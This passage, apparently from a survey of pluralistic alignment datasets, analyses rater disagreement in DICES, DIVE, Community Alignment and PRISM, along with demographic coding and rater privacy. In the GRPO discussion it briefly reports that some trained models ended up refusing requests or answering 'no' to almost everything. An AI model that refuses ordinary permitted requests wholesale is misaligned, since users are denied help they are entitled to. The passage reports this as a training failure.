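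Separate targets for each group avoid this problem but are noisier. The gap between White and Black raters on this conversation is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points, even though 48 people voted. Targets for narrower groups are even noisier. DICES-350 has only four multiracial women, so each woman's vote moves the group's target by 25 points.

Developers face the same choice when they test a model. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. Four models passed when the researchers compared them with panels drawn from all the DICES-350 raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the other three failed only in the Latine group. The researchers also warn against choosing panels for the variety of their labels when the raters' demographic groups are unknown, because varied labels may reflect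 either a minority view or noise.

### How a multilevel model separates groups from individuals

A gap like the one between Black and White raters could come from a few unusually strict people, and having the same people rate more conversations wouldn't rule this out. The 8,050 ratings from Black raters came from only 23 people, so a statistical test that treated the ratings as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

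*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that accounting for raters' habits from one item to the next can change how many raters per item a dataset should have. In a simulation of DICES, the best number on one metric was 40 when the simulation ignored those habits and 100 when it included them.

Homan and colleagues dealt with the problem by fitting Bayesian multilevel models to both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 101,286 ratings. In simplified form, each rating depends on a hidden score:

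score = conversation + rater + traits + chance

The first term is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general. The second is how strict the rater is compared with people who have the same traits. The third is a shift shared by everyone with a given trait, such as being over a certain age. Two cut-offs then divide the scores into safe, unsure and unsafe.

The model estimates all the terms together, along with the spread of raters' personal strictness, which it assumes follows a bell curve. If two strict people are responsible for a group's high average, the model can attribute the difference to their personal terms. If nearly everyone in the group is somewhat strict, a shared shift explains the data better. When a group has few members, these cases are hard to distinguish, and the model gives a wide range of plausible values.

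Ethnicity and gender had no clear effects by themselves, but age did. Older raters called fewer conversations unsafe. The researchers write the opposite in one passage of the results, but their table, graph and discussion all support the direction given here. The lynching conversation was an exception, since 67% of raters from Generation X or older called it unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

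The effect of gender depended on ethnicity. On the hidden score's scale, White women were 0.24 higher than White men, South Asian women were 0.69 higher than South Asian men, and East Asian women were 0.52 lower than East Asian men. Averaging over all women would partly cancel these opposite effects and make gender look less important than it is.

In an extreme case, averages by gender or ethnicity alone would completely hide the differences between groups of raters. Suppose that 40% of women and 20% of men in one ethnic group call a response unsafe, while in another 20% of women and 40% of men do. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 30% for women, for men and for each ethnic group. Someone who examined one trait at a time would conclude that neither gender nor ethnicity affected the ratings.

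But individuals differ at least as much as these groups do. Raters with the same recorded traits had a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the same scale (the paper reports the exponential of this figure, 2.25). The combinations of traits help to explain who disagrees with whom, but adding them barely improved the model's predictions. Once the model had terms for each rater and conversation, it explained about 60% of the variation with or without the combinations.

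Some of the more dramatic findings have weak support. The model estimated that Indigenous raters' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. The paper also reports a large effect of education among Indigenous raters, but the range of plausible values includes zero.

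### What DICES says about India and the United States

DICES-990 has raters in two countries, but the main analyses do little to compare the countries. Aroyo and colleagues focus on DICES-350 to save space, and Homan and colleagues' models have no term for country.

The closest evidence comes from South Asian raters, whose estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe was 11% in the first phase of collection and 63% in the third, which produced DICES-350. For White raters, it rose only from 7% to 13%. Because the third phase included more harmful conversations, Homan and colleagues considered whether raters of colour might be more sensitive to harm.

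Another explanation is that the raters had changed. The first phase included people in India, while everyone in the third lived in the United States. When the researchers replaced phase in their analysis with experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, the evidence that South Asian raters were more sensitive became much weaker. The difference between phases may therefore reflect where people lived, how the researchers recruited them or another change. Because the analysis doesn't clearly separate ethnicity from country, a developer can't use it to learn how Indian and American preferences differ.

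### How GRASP measures agreement within a group

A group of raters can be distinctive without being stricter than others, because its members may agree with one another about which responses are unsafe. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures this in three steps.

The group association index is the agreement among raters within a group divided by their agreement with raters outside it. Agreement within the group is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A similar calculation, using pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside it, gives the agreement with outsiders. An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. For White men in DICES-350, the index is 0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26.

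To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculate the index many times. Each person's 350 ratings stay together, so the random groups are drawn from the same strict and lenient raters as the real ones. If random groups rarely produce such an extreme value, the members of the demographic group probably have something in common.

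Age and gender alone showed no association in DICES-350. Latine raters had an index of 1.14. Among combinations of ethnicity and gender, White men had the highest index and Asian women the lowest, at 0.54. Only the index for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and that group had only nine raters. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

A value of 0.54 means that Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another. This may be because DICES-350 has a single "Asian" category. Homan and colleagues separated East Asian from South Asian women and found that the two groups differed from men in opposite directions. Merging two such groups would produce the kind of internal disagreement that GRASP detected.

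The lack of an age effect does not necessarily contradict the multilevel analysis, because the two methods measure different things and Homan and colleagues also used DICES-990. Another reason for caution is that at least one of the two age breakdowns of the 104 raters must be wrong. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 raters from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older, while the *GRASP* table adds up to 34 and 42.

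Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied the measure to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged how offensive social media comments were. About 24 people judged each comment, including at least three from every region. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. For the region around India it was 1.04, which was not significant. Raters from the same region therefore sometimes share a distinctive view, but not always. A model trained to predict "the Indian preference" may be averaging over people who agree with one another no more than they agree with people from other regions.

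### DIVE and the safety of images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied a similar design to images that AI generates from text. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The 637 raters, all in the United States or the United Kingdom, fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each group, so unlike DICES-350, DIVE has no group with only a handful of members.

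The total of 31,980 ratings is close to that of DICES-350, but Rastogi and colleagues distributed them differently. Each person judged about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings, usually one from each group. This provides more information about how each group rates across many images but less about any one image, since each ethnicity supplies only about six ratings of it.

Raters scored how harmful each image was to them and how harmful they thought others would find it, on five-point scales. The differences between broad groups were modest. A Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. Between the youngest and oldest groups, the probability was 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

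Grouping raters by a combination of traits again revealed more than grouping them by a single trait. The group association index was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but about 1.3 for Black millennials and 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. These were the only values that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's diverse raters with professional raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers. The main practical result is that the professionals and both classifiers often passed images that the DIVE raters considered harmful, especially images involving stereotypes or hate. All three judged 307 of the 450 images in that category safe.

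Because of how the researchers selected the images, the professionals probably missed a larger share of the harmful ones in DIVE than they would in the full public collection the images came from. Five professionals had already judged each image in that collection, and the researchers favoured images on which opinions were split or the professionals had overruled the person who submitted the image as unsafe. About half of the images in the original collection had been called unsafe by at least four of the five professionals, compared with only 11% in DIVE, where 37% had been called safe by all five. Having so many disputed images makes DIVE good for studying disagreement.

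## Deciding which responses raters compare, as Community Alignment did

Community Alignment deliberately varies the responses that raters compare. In most preference datasets, the candidate set, meaning the responses a rater sees for one prompt, usually consists of whatever language models write by default. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". One possible response wishes the user strength from their faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Religious users may prefer the first and secular users the second. If the models nearly always write the secular response, raters will compare several versions of it, and the dataset won't show that some raters wanted the religious one.

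### Why similar responses waste diverse raters

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why recruiting more people does not solve the problem. Let x be how religious a response is, from 0 to 1, and let w be how much a group of people values religious content. A simple reward model for that group would give two responses scores that differ by

r(A) − r(B) = w × (x_A − x_B) + other differences

Each vote changes w in proportion to x_A − x_B. If A is religious and B is secular, the difference is 1, and votes move w up or down until it fits the group's choices. If both responses are secular, the difference is 0, and w stays where it started no matter how many people vote or what they choose. Reward models for Brazil and France would then have the same w, and a researcher might conclude that the two countries agree about religion, even though no rater was shown a religious response.

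The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Community Alignment to make the same point, that the available responses limit what a model can learn from people who disagree.

### A survey of 15,000 people

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether language models leave out responses that many people want. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's adult population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the US. The 3,603 raters in the Community Alignment dataset are a separate group, recruited later from a data-labelling platform, and are much less representative.

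To decide which differences to study, the researchers first surveyed about 200 people per country on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's. They evaluated responses to ten prompts and wrote their own ideal responses to four more. Their preferences varied most along the two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

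The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, jokes or help with writing. Each came with four short responses from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default, and the researchers selected the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. In 70% of the sets, the opposite values came from an Inglehart–Welzel dimension. For example, when a user asked for ideas for redecorating a living room, the self-expression response emphasised personal style and the survival response emphasised durability. Professional translators produced the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions, and half of the Indian participants read the English version.

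Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked one response to each. A secular-rational or self-expression response counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. Someone who picked two secular-rational responses and one balanced one would score (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83 on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension. The main analysis excludes choices of the default response.

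In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many people fell into each of the four quadrants of the two dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's response with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. French, Italian and Portuguese responses varied slightly more, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

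### What the 41% means

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so the figure isn't the share of people who would be happy with a model's response.

It is also close to what random choices would produce. Of the 20 prompts each participant saw, about 14 varied an Inglehart–Welzel dimension, or seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Americans picked the default response 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per dimension. Three random choices from 0, 0.5 and 1 have a 17/27, or 63%, chance of averaging at least 0.5, and the chance of this happening on both dimensions is 0.63² = 0.40. If the models' lowest scores were about 0.5, a population with no consistent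 values would thus produce a match of about 40%.

The same problem affects the claim that people vary much more than models. The average of three random choices has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so scores would vary widely from person to person even if people had no stable differences. A model's score varies much less by chance because it averages the model's responses to all the prompts. Some of the variation among people is probably real, but researchers can't tell how much from the spread of the scores. They would need to test whether a person who picks a traditional response to one prompt tends to do so for others.

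Leaving out the default response also matters because participants chose it more often than the 25% expected from random choice among four options: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Many people seem to have been content with it. The researchers excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two responses of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. When they included it, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share in every country still leaned towards survival values, and scores remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

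None of this undermines the finding about the models themselves. Their scores leaned the same way throughout 20 rounds of sampling. When the researchers drew sets of four default responses, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional response, and a similar share contained no survival response.

### Large differences within countries, small ones between them

The scores had similar distributions in all five countries. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, but Zhang and colleagues found that they did not do so for these chatbot responses.

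They suggest that the countries' distributions are similar because the prompts are about everyday matters. Inglehart and Welzel used questions such as how important God is, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud people are of their country. Americans and Indians may answer those very differently and still want similar advice on public speaking. Noise is another possible reason, since a few near-random choices per person would also give every country a similar distribution centred on the middle.

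Either explanation is a problem for a country-conditioned reward model, whose scores depend on the country whose preferences it should predict. If people differ mainly from others in their own country, adding nationality improves the model's predictions little, at least for prompts and values like these. The model would need information about the individual, such as their earlier choices. The survey doesn't rule out larger national differences on politics or religion, or on style, such as length and formality.

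### Asking for different responses all at once

Researchers usually generate candidates by temperature sampling. The model writes each response separately and picks each word at random, following its own probabilities (at the usual temperature of 1). One response has no influence on the next. If a model writes a traditional response 10% of the time, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

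1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

The sets Zhang and colleagues sampled contained a response expressing traditional or survival values 20–40% of the time. Independent sampling would produce that rate if the models wrote such responses 5–12% of the time. Sampling from many models helps little when they all tend to give similar responses.

With negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this by having one model write the whole set together, with a prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The earlier responses are in the model's context, so it can make the later ones different. The prompt doesn't mention religion, security or any other specific value, yet it made all four Inglehart–Welzel values more common in the sets.

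Under temperature sampling, all four of GPT-4o's responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new prompt, one response treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another proposed talking through the task, a third suggested working on it for five minutes, and the last described slowing down as valuable in itself.

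### Training models on each kind of candidate set

To test whether more varied responses help models learn, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the dataset:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four separate responses to each prompt.
- The original PRISM responses, from 21 models, stayed in place.
- Llama wrote four responses together, using negatively correlated sampling.

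A GPT-4o judge then picked the response in each set that best expressed a target value, such as survival. The researchers did this for all four values and tried four methods of teaching each one to two Llama models. In prompt steering, they showed the model ten prompts with the preferred responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the preferred responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) started from the fine-tuned model and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also started from the fine-tuned model. The model wrote new responses, and the judge rewarded those that expressed the value better than a response in the dataset did.

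The same judge compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had achieved nothing. These are the results for DPO with the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Target value | Separate responses from one model | Original PRISM responses | Negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
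| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

With negatively correlated responses, the three methods that involve training scored 55–96%, and 7 of their 24 results were below 70%, mostly for secular-rational values. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which is roughly right, although the trained models reached 60–65% on survival values even with the original PRISM responses. Prompt steering worked less well, with six of its eight results below 60%. Negatively correlated responses beat both alternatives in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model. They helped even with self-expression, which the models already tended to express, because a model can't learn to express a value more strongly from responses that all express it equally.

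For GRPO, the comparison was not always fair. Some models trained on the less varied responses ended up refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger penalty to keep them close to the original model. That penalty also makes it harder to learn a new value. But negatively correlated responses also did better where the penalty was equal, such as with the larger Llama on self-expression (64% against 43% and 50%), and the DPO results in the table all used the same penalty.

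### A judge instead of raters

GPT-4o, rather than human raters, supplied the training labels for all three versions and also judged whether the training had worked. When its judgments were checked against 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. It received half a point when only GPT-4o or only the researchers called a tie.

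Zhang and colleagues reply that their main conclusion doesn't depend on the judge being right. Even if the judge's idea of survival values was mistaken, the task was to learn that idea, and the methods mostly failed when the responses were alike, even though the same judge wrote the labels and marked the results. This is a good defence of the negative finding that a model can learn little from a clearly labelled dataset if the responses are too similar.

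The experiment gives weaker support to the positive finding, because the judge behaves like a single rater who cares about only one value and applies it to thousands of prompts. Real people also care about accuracy, length and tone, and they may care little about values when they ask for a packing list. The experiment shows that models can learn a strong, simple preference from negatively correlated responses, but not that they can learn the weaker and more mixed preferences of people in Italy or India. Zhang and colleagues call the positive result comparatively weak because they tested only the Inglehart–Welzel values.

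The judge may also have rewarded models for announcing a point of view. One Llama model, trained on negatively correlated responses to favour secular-rational values, began its answer to a question about organic food with "From a scientific perspective". When the researchers generated responses for Community Alignment itself, they told Llama to avoid such openings.

### The dataset

Community Alignment was first released in July 2025. That autumn, a second wave of recruitment aimed at under-represented groups increased the number of comparisons by 21% and the number of raters by 13%.

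| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 192,137 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 3,196 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 63% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | 2,559 | 2,582 |
| Comparisons with written reasons | 28% | 44% |
| Median conversations per rater | 25 | 26 |

Zhang and colleagues reported the later total in the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The dataset includes subsets of raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

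Each conversation lasted two to four turns. The researchers supplied the first prompt, and the rater wrote the rest. At each turn, the rater picked one of four responses according to their personal opinion. For the first prompt, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated three responses by negatively correlated sampling and one default response. In later turns, all four responses came from negatively correlated sampling.

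This design combines the shared items of DICES with the self-written prompts of PRISM. But only the first turn of a conversation can use a supplied prompt, and every conversation has at least two turns, so at most half of the comparisons can be on supplied prompts. In the rest, as in PRISM, differences between countries may only reflect different topics.

Ten raters are also far fewer than the 60 or more in DICES. If five out of ten people choose a response, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points. A researcher who wants to compare agreement within and between countries therefore needs to combine many of the shared prompts.

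Language makes that comparison harder. The researchers created only 1,146 supplied prompts in English and had them translated, so the total of 2,582 must count translations separately. They report that Llama generated the responses to all prompts. If it answered each translation separately, raters in France and Brazil chose between different responses to the same question, and a difference in their choices could come from the responses rather than the raters. This is a real possibility, because some models expressed different values in Hindi than in English.

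The supplied prompts also avoid many subjects on which countries might disagree. Llama generated them too, and the researchers told it to leave out politics, human rights, hate speech, physical health and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. These exclusions would probably have ruled out a prompt about grief like the one in their own example. Kirk and colleagues, in contrast, designed PRISM to focus on values and cross-cultural controversies. When Community Alignment's raters wrote their own prompts, their instructions encouraged them to talk about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics, but only one person rated the responses to each of these prompts.

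Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, argue that both datasets mostly record preferences between generic chatbot responses and do not isolate the cultural values behind them. A Llama model they trained on Community Alignment moved moderately closer to India's cultural profile from an international study of managers, but not to Brazil's. However, a dataset could fail this test of cultural values and still predict which responses Brazilians choose.

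### What one choice out of four reveals

If a rater picks A from A, B, C and D, a developer can form three preference pairs, with A preferred to each of the others. The 233,319 comparisons therefore provide about 700,000 pairs, and a rater with the median of 67 comparisons provides about 200, which is enough to start studying individuals as well as countries. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses data from 200 of the dataset's English-language raters who had at least 50 usable pairs each, and their median was 225.

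The three pairs are not independent evidence, because one careless click could make all of them wrong. Choosing A also doesn't show whether the rater prefers B to C, B to D or C to D, which a full ranking would. Nor does it record how much better A was, or whether the rater thought all four responses were bad.

A less obvious difficulty is that similar responses split the vote. Suppose 40 of 100 raters want a religious response to a message about grief and 60 want a secular one. They see one religious response and three equally good secular ones. The religious response gets 40 votes, and each secular response gets about 20. In the pairs that set the religious response against any one of the secular responses, it wins 40 times and loses 20. A reward model trained on these pairs will predict that it beats each secular response with a probability of

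40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67

although 60% of the raters would have chosen the secular response if they had seen only those two. With one response of each kind, the model would have learned the correct figure of 40%.

Negatively correlated sampling should reduce this distortion because it produces fewer near-duplicates. Some may remain in the opening turns, where the default response can resemble one of the other three. The researchers excluded the default from their survey results because of the same imbalance. The imbalance could also create a false difference between countries. If the Hindi set had three traditional responses and the English set had three secular ones, Indians and Americans with identical tastes would appear to disagree.

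A single choice also does not show that a preference is stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same response from the same model 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The researchers searched for gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how common such gaps are. In a dataset that records only the winner, a change this large could turn a rejected response into the preferred one.

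The written reasons in Community Alignment help with some of these gaps. One rater said response C stood out because it stressed flexibility in balancing traditional values with modern challenges. Researchers can use such comments to separate people who chose a response for its values from people who liked its length or layout. Auditors also used them to find careless raters. But raters had to write in English even if they had read the responses in Hindi, Portuguese, French or Italian, so the comments may be least precise for the raters whose views earlier datasets lacked.

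## Recording nationality, language and demographics

Researchers often describe these datasets as recording raters' nationality, but they usually mean something other than citizenship, the word's legal meaning. PRISM's consent form listed nationality among the details the researchers would collect, but the survey asked participants only where they were born and where they lived, not what citizenship they held.

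### One rater, four labels

Consider a woman who was born in Brazil, holds an Italian passport through her grandfather, lives in France and rates chatbot responses in English. A user asks whether to move to another city for work, and she prefers the response that suggests discussing it with family first. The same choice can count as evidence about several places:

| Field the researcher uses | Where her choice counts |
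|---|---|
| Country of birth | Brazil |
| Citizenship | Italy, and also Brazil if she kept her first passport |
| Country of residence | France |
| Language of the task | English, together with raters in the United States and India |

The right field for recording a rater's nationality depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to serve people in France needs country of residence, which would include an Italian citizen living there. A researcher studying the influence of upbringing would prefer country of birth, although that is misleading for someone who emigrated as a baby, and PRISM doesn't record when people moved. Citizenship is the weakest guide in this example, since the rater may never have lived in Italy.

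PRISM's screening should have excluded a Brazilian woman living in France, but if Prolific's records were out of date, her profile would list both countries. DICES has no raters in France. Zhang and colleagues selected Community Alignment's raters by residence, but outside India they also confirmed that raters were native speakers of the national language, so a native speaker of Portuguese would not qualify in France. "France" in Community Alignment therefore means people who live in France and grew up speaking French, which leaves out many immigrants.

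Some countries' participant counts in PRISM change a lot depending on whether people are grouped by country of birth or country of residence. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but nobody reported living in either country. A model of Indian preferences trained on PRISM would be based on nine emigrants. Israel had 61 residents among the participants but only 47 who were born there, so at least 14 of the residents (23%) were born elsewhere. Africa has 118 participants by birth and 88 by residence. Kirk and colleagues' regional rankings use country of birth, although a chatbot company would usually want to know about residents.

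PRISM reports 75 countries of birth and 38 of residence, but these totals seem to count "Prefer not to say" as a country. Its published list contains 74 countries of birth and 37 of residence.

### Language

A rater's first language, their skill in the language of the task and the language of the text they read are separate variables. PRISM participants rated their own English on a five-point scale. 41% were not native speakers, and 49 people described their English as intermediate or basic, although fluency was a condition of entry. If participants in Chile preferred shorter responses than participants in Australia did, this could be because short responses are easier to read in a second language. Researchers can test this by using the ratings to compare native and non-native speakers, but PRISM does not record participants' first languages.

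In Community Alignment, raters outside India read responses in their national language. Zhang and colleagues assigned each rater in India to Hindi or English, whichever the person knew better. A native speaker of Tamil or Bengali could therefore take part only in a second language. Because of this split, researchers can compare Indians and Americans who both worked in English. Comparing the two Indian groups is less informative about language, because Indians who are more comfortable in English probably also differ in education and income from those more comfortable in Hindi.

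Community Alignment's instructions were in English everywhere, so all of its raters had to know some English. The researchers acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

### The three codebooks

The table combines PRISM's codebook, which lists the dataset's fields and possible answers, with the DICES survey and TensorFlow's list of released DICES fields. The last column shows how Zhang and colleagues selected raters for Community Alignment and which traits they set recruitment targets for.

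| Field | PRISM | DICES | Community Alignment: selection and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Chosen from a list | Not asked | Not a criterion |
| Country of residence | Chosen from a list | Place of recruitment: India or US | One of five countries |
| Citizenship | Not asked | Not asked | Not a criterion |
| Language | Self-rated English, plus the detected language of each text | Native language asked but not released | Native speaker of the national language; in India, Hindi or English |
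| Age | Six bands | Three generations | Target shares |
| Gender | Three options or own words | Four codes | Target shares |
| Ethnicity | Own words, grouped afterwards | Own words and six codes | Target shares from a census or substitute |
| Religion | Own words, grouped afterwards | Not asked | No target |
| Education | Eight levels | Three codes | Target shares |
| Work and marital status | Asked | Not asked | No target |
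| Political views | Not asked | Not asked | No target |

Only the larger part of DICES has a location field. PRISM also records which country's recruitment study each person joined, so a participant's profile can list three different countries.

Raj tested whether traits including political orientation explain differences between PRISM participants, but the PRISM survey did not ask about politics. If someone inferred participants' political orientation from other information, errors could hide a real effect.

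### Ethnicity and religion in people's own words

Answers chosen from a fixed list are easy to analyse and to compare with a census, but whoever writes the list decides which identities participants can report. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no ready-made list suited people from so many countries. They received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion.

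To make groups large enough for statistical analysis, the researchers first had OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo sort the answers. It made some mistakes, such as classifying "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels independently, agreeing on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases, and discussed the rest. Their agreement may be high partly because both were checking the same suggested labels.

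When a participant described their ethnicity with a term like "american", the researchers used the ethnicity the person had previously given to Prolific. If Prolific had none, they recorded "Prefer not to say". The 86 people in that group therefore include both those who declined to answer and those whose answer didn't fit a category.

Religion was difficult in another way, because people can belong to a religion without believing in it. The researchers generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, so an atheist who identifies as culturally Jewish and an observant Jew would share a label, even though they might want very different responses to a question about prayer. The simplified version of the field loses more detail, because it puts agnostic and "spiritual" participants under "No Affiliation", and Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs under "Other". PRISM also includes the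 original descriptions, so other researchers can group them differently.

### Why American categories fail elsewhere

In the larger DICES set, Aroyo and colleagues use American categories to classify the 173 raters as Black, White, Asian, Latine or multiracial. Although 93 of the raters were in India, only 53 of the 173 are classified as Asian, so at least 40 raters in India must be in some other group.

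Many of them may be among the 66 people listed as multiracial, a surprisingly large number since the smaller set has only 16. This group may also include people who gave no usable answer, since the larger set lists a race for every rater but is missing many ages. The released data include raters' own descriptions of their race, so researchers can check the labels against them before using them.

Correct labels would not have helped much, because nearly everyone in India would be labelled "Asian", which does not capture the divisions that matter there. The Indian census instead records religion, language and membership of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are historically disadvantaged groups.

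In Brazil's census, people choose their colour or race from white, black, brown, yellow and indigenous. Tens of millions choose brown (*parda*), which has no exact American equivalent. "Multiracial" suggests parents of different races, while *parda* also describes appearance. "Latino" is too broad, because it could apply to almost the whole population.

The French census doesn't collect data on race or ethnicity. In 2007 the country's Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect such data for studies of diversity. American forms have traditionally counted people of North African origin as white, so using their categories in France would hide one of the country's most discussed ethnic divisions.

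Zhang and colleagues took their ethnicity targets for Community Alignment from each country's census or the best available alternative. This respects local categories, but "balanced by ethnicity" therefore describes a different procedure in each country. Ethnicity also can't be a single variable across countries in a reward model, which would need to learn the effect of being *pardo* in Brazil separately from the effect of being Black in the United States.

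### What a self-description adds

Two women of the same age, religion and education in the same Mexican city can want opposite things from a chatbot. Participants in PRISM's survey described themselves in writing, and the researchers suggested that they think of what they would teach their children or look for in friends. These descriptions, which averaged 241 characters, could show that one woman cares most about duty to her parents and the other about independence, which none of the demographic fields records. Participants also wrote instructions for an imaginary AI model, which show more directly what they want from a chatbot.

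Raters tend to describe themselves in similar and flattering ways, which limits the usefulness of self-descriptions. Honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes, and saying that one values honesty does little to distinguish one rater from another. Researchers also have to interpret the descriptions before they can count anything in them, and raters who write more reveal more about themselves.

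Some participants might also have had a chatbot write their self-descriptions, which would then give the chatbot's account of good values. Kirk and colleagues asked them not to and inspected a random sample of 25, none of which looked machine-written. Even if every judgment was correct, a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as about 11%.

### How a few traits identify someone

Detailed profiles make raters easier to identify. PRISM's country table lists one resident of Iceland, where Prolific had only 11 eligible workers. Anyone who knows that a friend in Iceland took part can use the country alone to find that friend's profile and conversations about subjects such as religion, abortion or problems at work.

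Larger samples offer less protection than they seem to. PRISM has 65 residents of Chile. Suppose a woman among them tells a colleague that she took part, and the colleague looks for her profile. If each trait is as common in Chile as in the whole dataset, and the traits are independent, the search goes as follows:

| What the colleague knows about her | Expected matches among the other 64 people | Chance that nobody else matches |
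|---|---|---|
| She is a woman | 31 | Almost 0% |
| She is also aged 55–64 | 4 | 2% |
| She also has a postgraduate degree | 0.6 | 52% |
| She is also divorced or separated | 0.05 | 95% |

A colleague could probably identify a woman in Chile who took part from four ordinary facts, but what helps the colleague most is knowing that she took part. Thousands of women in Chile fit the same description, so a stranger with only the dataset could not name her from these traits. A stranger might still recognise her from something she wrote, and her profile would then reveal the rest.

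### Protections and what they cost

PRISM replaces each person's Prolific ID with a new one. To serve the dataset's purpose, the new ID has to link a participant's survey to all their conversations, but this also means that someone who recognises a participant from one conversation can find the rest. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, which may deter researchers but won't stop someone willing to break the rules.

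Kirk and colleagues also scanned PRISM for personal information. Their software looked for phone numbers and email addresses, and flagged 167 of the 38,183 texts that participants wrote. The researchers read all 167 and found no real cases. The scan would have missed identifying descriptions, such as a participant writing that they were the only female priest in a small town. Community Alignment's instructions told raters to leave out their names, addresses and other identifying details.

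DICES relies more on withholding data to protect raters' privacy. TensorFlow's list of released fields omits the survey's questions on sexual orientation, disability and native language, and gives age only as one of three generations. Aroyo and colleagues cite recruitment and statistical needs, rather than privacy, as their reasons for using few groups, but broad groups still protect raters. However, DICES releases raters' own wording for their race, which undoes some of this protection.

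Coarser fields would make the woman in Chile harder to identify. If PRISM recorded only whether she was 55 or older and whether she had a degree, and left out marital status, about 3.6 of the other 64 people would match her. The chance that she was the only match would fall from 95% to 2%.

Merging age bands loses detail. Suppose 70% of people aged 55–64 and 40% of those aged 65 or over prefer a certain response. With PRISM's numbers in each band, the merged group would show 60%, and nobody could tell that most of the oldest people did not prefer it. Merging countries would do more harm, because a dataset for comparing countries can coarsen almost any field except country. Replacing "Chile" with "Latin America" would hide the woman among 133 residents, but nobody could then train a model of Chilean preferences.

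### Consent and European law

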